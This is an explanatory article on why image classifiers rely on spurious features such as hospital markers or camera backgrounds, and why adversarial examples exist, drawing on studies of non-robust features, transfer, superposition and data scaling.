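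In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia study suggests that this is necessary but not sufficient. Mount Sinai and the NIH both did so, but their proportions of positive cases differed almost thirtyfold, so recognising the hospital could still help the network predict pneumonia.

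How a dataset is put together seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four COVID-19 X-ray datasets. It found differences in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in the three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of spurious features.

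Performance can also drop within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on test patients from its original dataset, but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that included patients from almost a year later. The drop alone does not prove that a spurious feature was responsible, because the patients and the disease may have changed too.

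### Animals at new camera sites

The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues helps separate the effect of the background from other causes. The error rate rose from 19.06% at familiar sites to 41.04% at new ones. A fixed camera photographs the same scene for months, so a classifier can learn which animals tend to appear in front of which bushes.

Cropping each picture to the animal greatly reduced the error rate, to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site. This suggests that the background doesn't explain the whole gap, although a cropped picture still shows some of it. The sites also differ in lighting, type of camera and viewing angle.

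The drop was smaller when networks only had to find the animal, without naming it. Their score (mean average precision) fell from about 77% at familiar sites to about 71% at new ones. Locating an animal seems to depend less on site-specific cues than identifying it does.

How developers divide their images between training and test sets also affects how much of the problem they see. Beery and colleagues found that splitting the images at a single date made the test harder, because the vegetation and the mix of species change with the seasons. They used alternate days instead, to compare old and new sites more cleanly. A developer who wants to know how a classifier will do next year would learn more from the split by date.

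### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the pneumonia experiment, the internal score favoured the worse network. More often, perhaps, the score cannot separate good classifiers from bad ones at all. The formula for accuracy shows how this happens. When 95% of the test images are aligned, one extra point of accuracy on aligned images makes up for a loss of 19 points on conflicting ones. These four hypothetical classifiers therefore have the same test score:

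| Accuracy on aligned images | Accuracy on conflicting images | Score with 95% aligned | Score with 10% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 41% | 96.1% | 46.8% |
| 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 97% | 79% | 96.1% | 80.8% |
| 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but differ in ways that matter in use. The data and the training objective do not determine which classifier the developer gets. That can depend on something as arbitrary as the network's random starting parameters.

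"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020) describes 50 ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The networks had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some artificially degraded images, such as pixelated ones. Networks that detect eye disease showed the same pattern when tested on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

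The choice of training images can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on different selections of 10% of the Waterbirds images. Selections that gave similar average accuracy often gave very different worst-group accuracy.

Developers usually train several versions of a classifier and keep the one with the best score on held-out images. If the versions differ only on images where the spurious feature conflicts with the true class, developers are in effect choosing at random or choosing the version that relies most on that feature. They can tell such versions apart only by testing them on images from outside the collection or by scoring each group separately.

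Choosing between versions of a classifier also has limits, because it helps only if at least one version has learned to do without the site-specific cues. Beery and colleagues used images from one extra camera site to choose the version they expected to do best at new sites, and the 41.04% error rate is for the version they chose.

### More images of the same kind

Developers often respond to a failing classifier by collecting more training data. But if the new images come from the same source, relying on the background helps the classifier just as much during training as it did before, as the example of cows and camels showed.

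More images of the same kind can still help somewhat. A collection ten times as large has ten times as many conflicting images, from which a network can learn what the core feature looks like in unusual settings. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random subset has about the same proportions as the full set, so the drop must have come from having fewer images.

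The benefit of more training images may run out quickly. Beery and colleagues trained their classifier on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images from each of their ten training sites. Accuracy at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so the last doubling of the data added only 0.4 points. Xiao and colleagues also found that training on sixteen times as many images barely changed the background gap of their ImageNet classifiers.

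The camera-trap classifier would have needed about 10,000 training images of a species to be as accurate at new sites as it was at familiar sites with 500. This estimate comes from lines fitted through widely scattered points, so the factor of 20 is only approximate.

### Images from a new source

Adding images from another source makes a dataset more varied, but it can also create a spurious feature. In a dataset from Mount Sinai alone, the hospital's characteristic marks don't help predict pneumonia, because they appear equally on images with and without the disease. Once a developer adds the NIH images, the same marks become a strong clue, because at the rates Zech and colleagues recorded, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times higher for an image from Mount Sinai than for one from the NIH.

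In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding training data from a second hospital does harm. They combined four public collections of chest X-rays in pairs and trained classifiers for nine findings. In 43% of the settings, a classifier trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than a classifier trained on data from only one of them, even though the added data made the training set more similar to the test set. Balancing disease rates between the hospitals sometimes helped, but not reliably.

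In the other 57% of settings, adding data from the second hospital did not reduce worst-group accuracy. Pooling also did no visible harm in one example from the pneumonia study. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three networks when tested in Indiana, at 0.815, although the margin of error was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The extra data may have improved the network while also making its internal score much too high.

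The number of sources matters as well. Beery and colleagues found that adding training sites beyond two, up to their maximum of ten, hardly changed accuracy at new camera sites. They expected the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with many more than ten. With only a few sites, a network can perhaps learn the peculiarities of each one, which becomes harder as the number grows.

### Training on images from the whole web

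CLIP models learn from hundreds of millions of images and captions collected from the web, a far more varied source than any single hospital or set of cameras. In early tests, CLIP models seemed much less sensitive to changes in setting than classifiers trained on ImageNet. But researchers had mostly built those tests around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, CounterAnimal, around the mistakes of CLIP models. It has two groups of animal photographs. One shows each animal against a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and the other shows it against a less common one, such as grass. CLIP models with different designs and training data all lost considerable accuracy on the less common backgrounds, and ImageNet classifiers lost less.

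The result suggests that web-scale data changes which backgrounds mislead a model without removing the problem. It does not show that ImageNet is the better training set in general, because a test built around one kind of model's mistakes tends to make that kind look worse, just as the earlier tests had favoured CLIP. Larger CLIP models and models trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller drops, so data quality made a difference, while quantity alone did not.

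Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, learn from still broader data. A model asked about the weather in a picture of someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine may answer "rainy" because umbrellas usually go with rain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 vision-language models for this kind of error, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

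The researchers began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of those 194 questions, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions where the feature reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

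On the 124 original images, the best models got 37.9% right, while random guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same tests, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and a question that misleads one model is likely to mislead similar ones. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test. On these, o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. But the generated images also came from questions chosen for their effect on some model, so the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in everyday use. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released more capable ones.

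### Images that break the correlation

Adding images in which the spurious feature and the label disagree has a much larger effect than adding more ordinary images. In the cows and camels example, the background matched the animal 95% of the time, and the classifier could identify the animal from its shape 90% of the time. Adding about 560 conflicting photographs to a collection of 10,000 would lower the background's reliability below 90%, so an ideal learner would rely more on shape. Adding ordinary photographs would not have this effect, no matter how many were added. Real networks may need more than 560 conflicting photographs because they tend to rely more on cues that are easy to extract.

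Experiments support this, including those with Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 described earlier. In the pneumonia study, the gap between internal and external test performance closed when the two hospitals had equal disease rates. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise notes in its introduction that, for medical images, more data does not necessarily prevent reliance on spurious features, while less biased data can reduce it.

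In all these cases, someone had to know the spurious feature to break its link with the label. Yang and colleagues tested whether varied examples also help with spurious features that are absent from the additional training data. They gave two models additional training on generated images for some of their 124 questions, then tested them on original images for other questions, which involved different misleading features. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary questions.

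| Additional training | Llama, misleading images | Llama, ordinary images | Qwen, misleading images | Qwen, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Both kinds | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Additional ordinary questions made little difference, while the misleading images roughly doubled the models' accuracy on features not covered in this training. Each test used only about 25 of the original images, so the percentages are rough.

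The improvement came with a drop of 14 to 17 points on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on spurious features for part of their usual performance. But the models could also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is always wrong for the misleading images. That would help on those images and hurt on ordinary ones. Using a mixture of both kinds of image reduced the drop, as would be expected under either explanation.

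## Why can a change too small to notice flip a classification?

An image contains so many pixel values that a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014, starting from the simplest kind of classifier.

### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. To lower the score as far as possible, an attacker who may change each input by at most ε lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. With *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, the score moves by

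$$\varepsilon \times m \times n$$

In words: multiply the permitted change per input by the average size of the weights and by the number of inputs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight is 0.001 in size and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps, the attacker can move the score by up to 4.72. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, this is enough to lower the classifier's confidence in that class from 88% to 6%.

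Random changes of the same size move the score far less because they mostly cancel out. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each input, the score would typically move by about 0.012, or 388 times less. A classifier can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. To see whether random noise would protect a neural network, they also trained one on randomly altered images. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples.

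Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their evidence was that an attack that treats the network as linear for small changes to the image worked on several kinds of network.

This shows that a linear approximation is good enough for the attacker. It does not show that linearity is the cause, since adversarial training made a network of the same kind much more resistant. Having many inputs isn't enough to cause the problem either. Suppose that, in the example above, each pixel's average value were 0.25 above the midpoint in one class and 0.25 below it in the other. A typical score would then be about 37.6, and an attack that moved it by 4.72 would rarely change the label. The linear account does not explain why training gives so much weight to patterns so faint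 that a small perturbation can reverse them.

### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues answer that these faint patterns predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

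In words: on average, the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this test, because the attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

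Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements for telling dogs from cats. The coarse one averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The faint one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both have a usefulness of 0.89, so standard training would use the faint one too. If an attacker can change the measurements by 0.2 in the L2 norm, the coarse measurement's usefulness falls to 0.72 and the faint measurement's to −0.89.

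| Measurements used | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse only | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| Faint only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, weighted for the best ordinary accuracy | 99.8% | 49% |

Standard training favours the classifier that uses both the coarse and the faint measurement, since it makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary images. But the faint measurement's values are so small that the classifier has to give it ten times the weight of the coarse one, which makes the classifier easy to attack.

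Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this example with bell-shaped distributions. They find that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The limit on the attacker depends only on the size of the change, whatever its direction, while the classifier gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. Adversarial training reduces this mismatch, making the classifier less sensitive to the faint feature even though that feature is informative.

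### Training on images that look mislabelled

The theory predicts that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the class they imitate. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and aeroplanes.

They first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They limited each change to 0.5 in the L2 norm, which is about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. They then replaced the image's label with the target class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "frog", although it still looks like a dog.

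Finally, they trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on the original test set, which had unaltered pictures and correct labels. In one version, they chose the targets at random. In another, they used a fixed rule, so all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs in nine classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on ImageNet test set |
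|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet set. If the perturbations had only exploited a quirk of the original classifier, the new one would have learned that quirk and failed on ordinary images. The result with fixed targets is especially striking because a classifier that learned to label dog shapes as frogs would misclassify every dog in the test set.

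Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the theory's definitions to medical scans.

The random-target version has a weakness, however. Random labels have no correlation with the visible content of the images, but the perturbation can then add a slight one. Pushing a picture towards "frog" may make it very slightly greener, for example, and a new classifier could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten simple features that he could prove to be robust. A linear classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target images. Goh describes this as a weak lower bound, so more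 complex robust features could account for more of the 63.3%. (He compares his figure with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet result.)

With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The visible features pointed to the wrong class, as intended, so they can't explain the 43.7% accuracy. The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower accuracy.

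The definition also covers features whose fragile part predicts nothing. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the example of a feature that adds a robust, informative signal to a fragile, meaningless one, which would count as both useful and non-robust. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that classifiers relying on such mixtures would have failed the fixed-target test, because an attack would reverse only the meaningless part and the new classifier would learn to link the informative part with the wrong label. The experiment thus supports a stronger claim than the definition makes, that some fragile signals are themselves predictive.

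### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, standard training on a dataset without them should produce a more robust classifier. To build such a dataset, Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network and treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer as robust features. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until its robust features matched those of the training image, then gave it the training image's label. Anything left over from the unrelated image had no connection with that label, so in principle only the robust features were informative.

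As a control, they built another dataset in the same way from an ordinary network's features. Standard training on the robustified images gave a classifier with some resistance to attack, while the control images gave almost none. Crawford and colleagues' replication on CIFAR-10 shows both the effect and its limits. The budgets are in the L-infinity norm:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
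|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, control images | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At the smaller budget, changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%. Engstrom and colleagues argue that results like this rule out any explanation based only on the network's design or the standard training method. This result is a problem for the linear account as a complete explanation, since the networks had the same nearly linear parts with both sets of images.

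But the benefit disappears at 8/255. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found limited protection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, where a classifier trained on robustified images scored 12.4% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of 4/255. They conclude that some of the vulnerability comes from the model rather than the data.

Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. They used the features of the network trained on robustified images to build another dataset. The new images looked much more like those built from an ordinary network than like the robustified ones. The network had apparently used non-robust features, even though its training images were supposed to contain no informative ones.

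A change too small to notice could flip a classification if robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that a network may respond to a small part of something people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. That texture is easy to alter, but it is part of the dog, not an unrelated pattern in the dataset.

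To test this, they trained networks on the deliberately mislabelled images, from which a network should learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested them on robustified images, in which only robust features should be informative. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. With random targets, accuracy on the robustified CIFAR-10 images was 21% to 23%. With fixed targets, which rule out the leakage that Goh described, it was 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The evidence from a nine-class ImageNet dataset is stronger, because accuracy with fixed targets was 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing.

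The robustified test images may still have contained separate non-robust patterns, which would also raise these scores. But if Springer and colleagues are right, no one can cleanly divide an image into robust and non-robust parts, and the theory that these are two separate sets of features needs revising.

### Why adversarial examples transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others with a different design or different training images, so an attacker may not need access to the target network. On the feature account, this happens because networks trained on the same kind of data learn many of the same predictive patterns, and reversing one of these patterns affects every network that learned it.

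Ilyas and colleagues looked for a link between transfer and shared features. They trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet50, and measured how much each design learned by its accuracy on the ordinary test set. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet50 were more likely to fool standard networks of the designs that had learned more. Five designs is a small sample, but this is the relationship one would expect if the networks used similar features.

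Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust features are shared even more widely. They rebuilt images from one network's features and tested whether an ordinary ResNet50 could classify them. It classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from another ordinary network, and 79.9% when they came from a network trained to resist very small perturbations (1/16 in the L2 norm). Similarly, adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong label rarely transferred from an ordinary network to other architectures, but transferred much more often from a slightly robust one. Shared features therefore seem to explain transfer, but the most fragile features are not the most widely shared.

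What a network learns also depends on its training task. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on labelled images with three self-supervised methods, which need no labels: filling in hidden parts of an image, removing added noise, and matching two altered versions of the same image. To test what each network had learned, they used labels to train a linear classifier on its internal features.

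They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from either robust or non-robust features, then divided the accuracy by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. Across the four training methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

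Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and are not truly useful. Their results limit the idea that any network will pick up the same fragile patterns from the data. But the dispute is partly about what "useful" should mean. Ilyas and colleagues defined it as correlation with the label, and a pattern can predict the label without helping a network fill in a missing patch.

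Non-robust features can harm classification even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and argues that these features mislead the standard networks.

### Adversarial examples that use no shared feature

Some adversarial examples don't depend on a predictive feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made such examples by altering each CIFAR-10 image so that one network gave a chosen wrong label while ten other networks of the same design still gave the correct one. This steered the attack away from patterns the networks shared. He then tested the images on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

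| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: correct label on ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: label predicted by the fixed rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last row counts answers that match the wrong label given to the visible object in training, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's images learned to give these wrong labels and learned almost nothing about the correct ones. His perturbations could fool a network without containing any useful information about the target class.

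The ordinary attack in the same experiment is also a reason for caution about the original result. Its classifier followed the visible object 40.4% of the time and the non-robust features 23.7% of the time. When Nakkiran used the L2 norm, it followed the object less often (27.3%) than the non-robust features (33.2%). Which kind of feature a network prefers therefore depends on how researchers make the perturbations.

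Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. His images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from some faint noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a ResNet18 had fit 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its classification of almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training early, the network was robust. The vulnerability here came from overfitting, which more or cleaner data might reduce.

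Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the "bugs" in a network would not be enough to make it safe. They added that Nakkiran's examples support the feature account of transfer, since the examples that a new classifier learned nothing from also failed to fool other networks.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is by training four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random starting point. They measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had changed class. A value near 0 means that the attack exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues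 call an adversarial bug.

The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1. It also includes sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for parameters that keep the loss low even when they change slightly.

| Perturbation budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
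| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For a standard network, bugs were common among the attacks that succeeded with the smallest changes, but at 8/255 almost every successful attack also affected the copies. Larger changes were needed to fool adversarially trained networks, and bugs still made up 36.6% of the successful attacks on them at 8/255.

Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer but didn't make the shared features any harder to alter. The average change needed to alter them was 0.013 in the L-infinity norm with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that bugs and easily altered shared features are separate weaknesses.

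Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Their measure also assumes that whatever fools all the copies must be a feature of the data. But the copies have the same design and training method, so they could share a flaw that has little to do with the data.

### How networks store their features

Features can also interfere with one another inside the network. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 internal numbers, so some of the directions it uses for classes must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that ordinary images cause little interference because they activate only a few features at a time. An attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally, and the small overlaps then add up, as the small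 pixel changes do in the linear account.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition and report that adversarial training reduces it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to combine this idea with the feature account. A network that drops its non-robust features during adversarial training has fewer features to store, so they overlap less. The dropped features had interfered with others more, on average, than those the network kept. This result fits both theories, so it can't settle whether attacks succeed mainly because features are fragile or because they overlap.

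## Why does more data not remove adversarial examples?

The effect of more training images depends on the training method. Standard training uses any pattern that predicts the label, including fragile patterns that small changes to an image can disrupt, so extra images only help the classifier measure those patterns more precisely. Adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile patterns. More images make an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but the improvement is slow, and accuracy on adversarial examples may level off well below 100%.

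### Unlimited data and standard training

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show why a classifier can remain vulnerable however much data it has. Suppose the classifier must tell dogs (label +1) from cats (label −1) using 10,001 features. One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 10,000 is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats.

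A single weak feature is almost useless on its own, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses only this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the expected average for a dog from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The same attack would not change the sign of the strong feature, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

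The effect of more data can be worked out for a classifier that has to learn the weak features from examples. Suppose it weights each weak feature by how well that feature matched the label in training, and ignores the strong one. Its approximate accuracy is then:

| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
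| Unlimited | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Adding the strong feature does not remove the vulnerability. The statistically ideal classifier, which weights all 10,001 features correctly, is 99.95% accurate on ordinary inputs but only about 0.6% accurate once an attacker has shifted the weak features. Unlimited data would bring standard training closer to this classifier, because it would only confirm that the weak features predict the label well.

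Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. After the attack, a dog's weak features look like those of a cat. Of every 100 dogs, 95 have a correct strong feature, so after the attack they look just like the 5 cats in every 100 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier can't tell these dogs from those cats, so it can get the dogs right only by getting the cats wrong. If its ordinary accuracy is 99%, it can misclassify only about one of the five cats, so it can get at most a fifth of the 95 attacked dogs right, for a robust accuracy of 19%. In general, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

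The researchers found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. As they added weaker pixels, ordinary accuracy rose and robustness fell.

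The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that networks trained on photographs do learn fragile patterns that predict the label. In the model, no classifier can be both robust and more than 95% accurate, but this may not be true of photographs, since people seem to manage both. Tsipras and colleagues point out that standard training could favour fragile patterns even if a better classifier exists. More data may help with a different kind of adversarial example, which comes from overfitting, as in Nakkiran's experiment with mislabelled images.

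### Models trained on billions of images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways, including changing the colours, overlaying semi-transparent geometric patterns and adding corruptions such as blur. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the alteration.

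Models trained on more images were harder to fool. The line that best fitted the results was

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

Each tenfold increase in training images is associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the predicted rate, which falls from about 36% to 23% across the range in the study. If this trend continued, reaching a rate of 10% would take about 260 trillion images. Yet DINOv2-G, the most robust model in the study, had a rate of 10.3% after training on only 142 million carefully selected images, so the number of images cannot be the main factor.

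Larger models also tend to have larger training sets. The correlation between the two was 0.59, so some of the apparent benefit of data may come from model size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted a second equation that separates them:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{training images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

For a model with 300 million parameters, the two equations give very different pictures of what more data does:

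| Training images | Predicted from data alone | Predicted with model size held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| 14 million | 32.9% | 28.2% |
| 400 million | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| 22 billion | 22.8% | 26.7% |

With model size held fixed, the benefit of more data shrinks from more than 13 points to about 2. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from 36 models that also differed in design, training method and data quality. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

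These attacks were also very different from the ones in Tsipras and colleagues' model. They were visible, had no size limit and were made without access to the model's parameters. Zimmerli and colleagues leave for future work attacks that calculate a change for each pixel. Their results are better evidence of how models cope with unusual images than of whether more data protects against tiny, targeted changes.

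Training on altered images had a clearer effect. A ResNet50 trained further on images with geometric patterns came close to human accuracy on such images, while an ordinary ResNet50 did badly even when the patterns were faint. The improvement extended to patterns with different shapes but not to new colours.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

In the dogs and cats model, no amount of data gives a classifier that is both robust and highly accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a model in which such a classifier does exist but takes many more examples to find.

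Their model also has two classes, and each example is a list of *d* numbers. The class averages differ by a similar amount in each number, but random noise hides most of the difference. The noise grows with the fourth root of *d*, which keeps the task just easy enough to learn from a single labelled example. A classifier trained on that one example is wrong at most 1% of the time on ordinary data, because errors in its many weights largely cancel out.

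They do not cancel out under attack, since the attacker can choose a direction for each number separately. To withstand this, a classifier needs a fairly accurate estimate of the class difference in each number. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in an estimate by √*n*, so the noise falls to the size of the class difference after roughly √*d* examples. For an attacker who can change each number by ε, the number of examples needed is roughly

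$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The number of examples required grows with the square of the budget ε and the square root of the number of inputs. This leaves out a constant and a slowly growing logarithmic factor, and it applies only when ε is above a small threshold. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 by 32, so the formula would require seven times as many examples.

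Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. Because noise dominates the data, the best estimate of the class difference from only a few examples is small in every coordinate. If every coordinate is smaller than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from a new example. This removes all the information the learner can use to tell the classes apart, and its accuracy falls to about 50%.

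But in this model, simple averaging over enough examples gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even without adversarial training. Standard training gives different results in the two models because Tsipras and colleagues assume that the most informative features are fragile, while Schmidt and colleagues assume that the main difficulty is estimating robust features accurately. Photographs may combine both problems.

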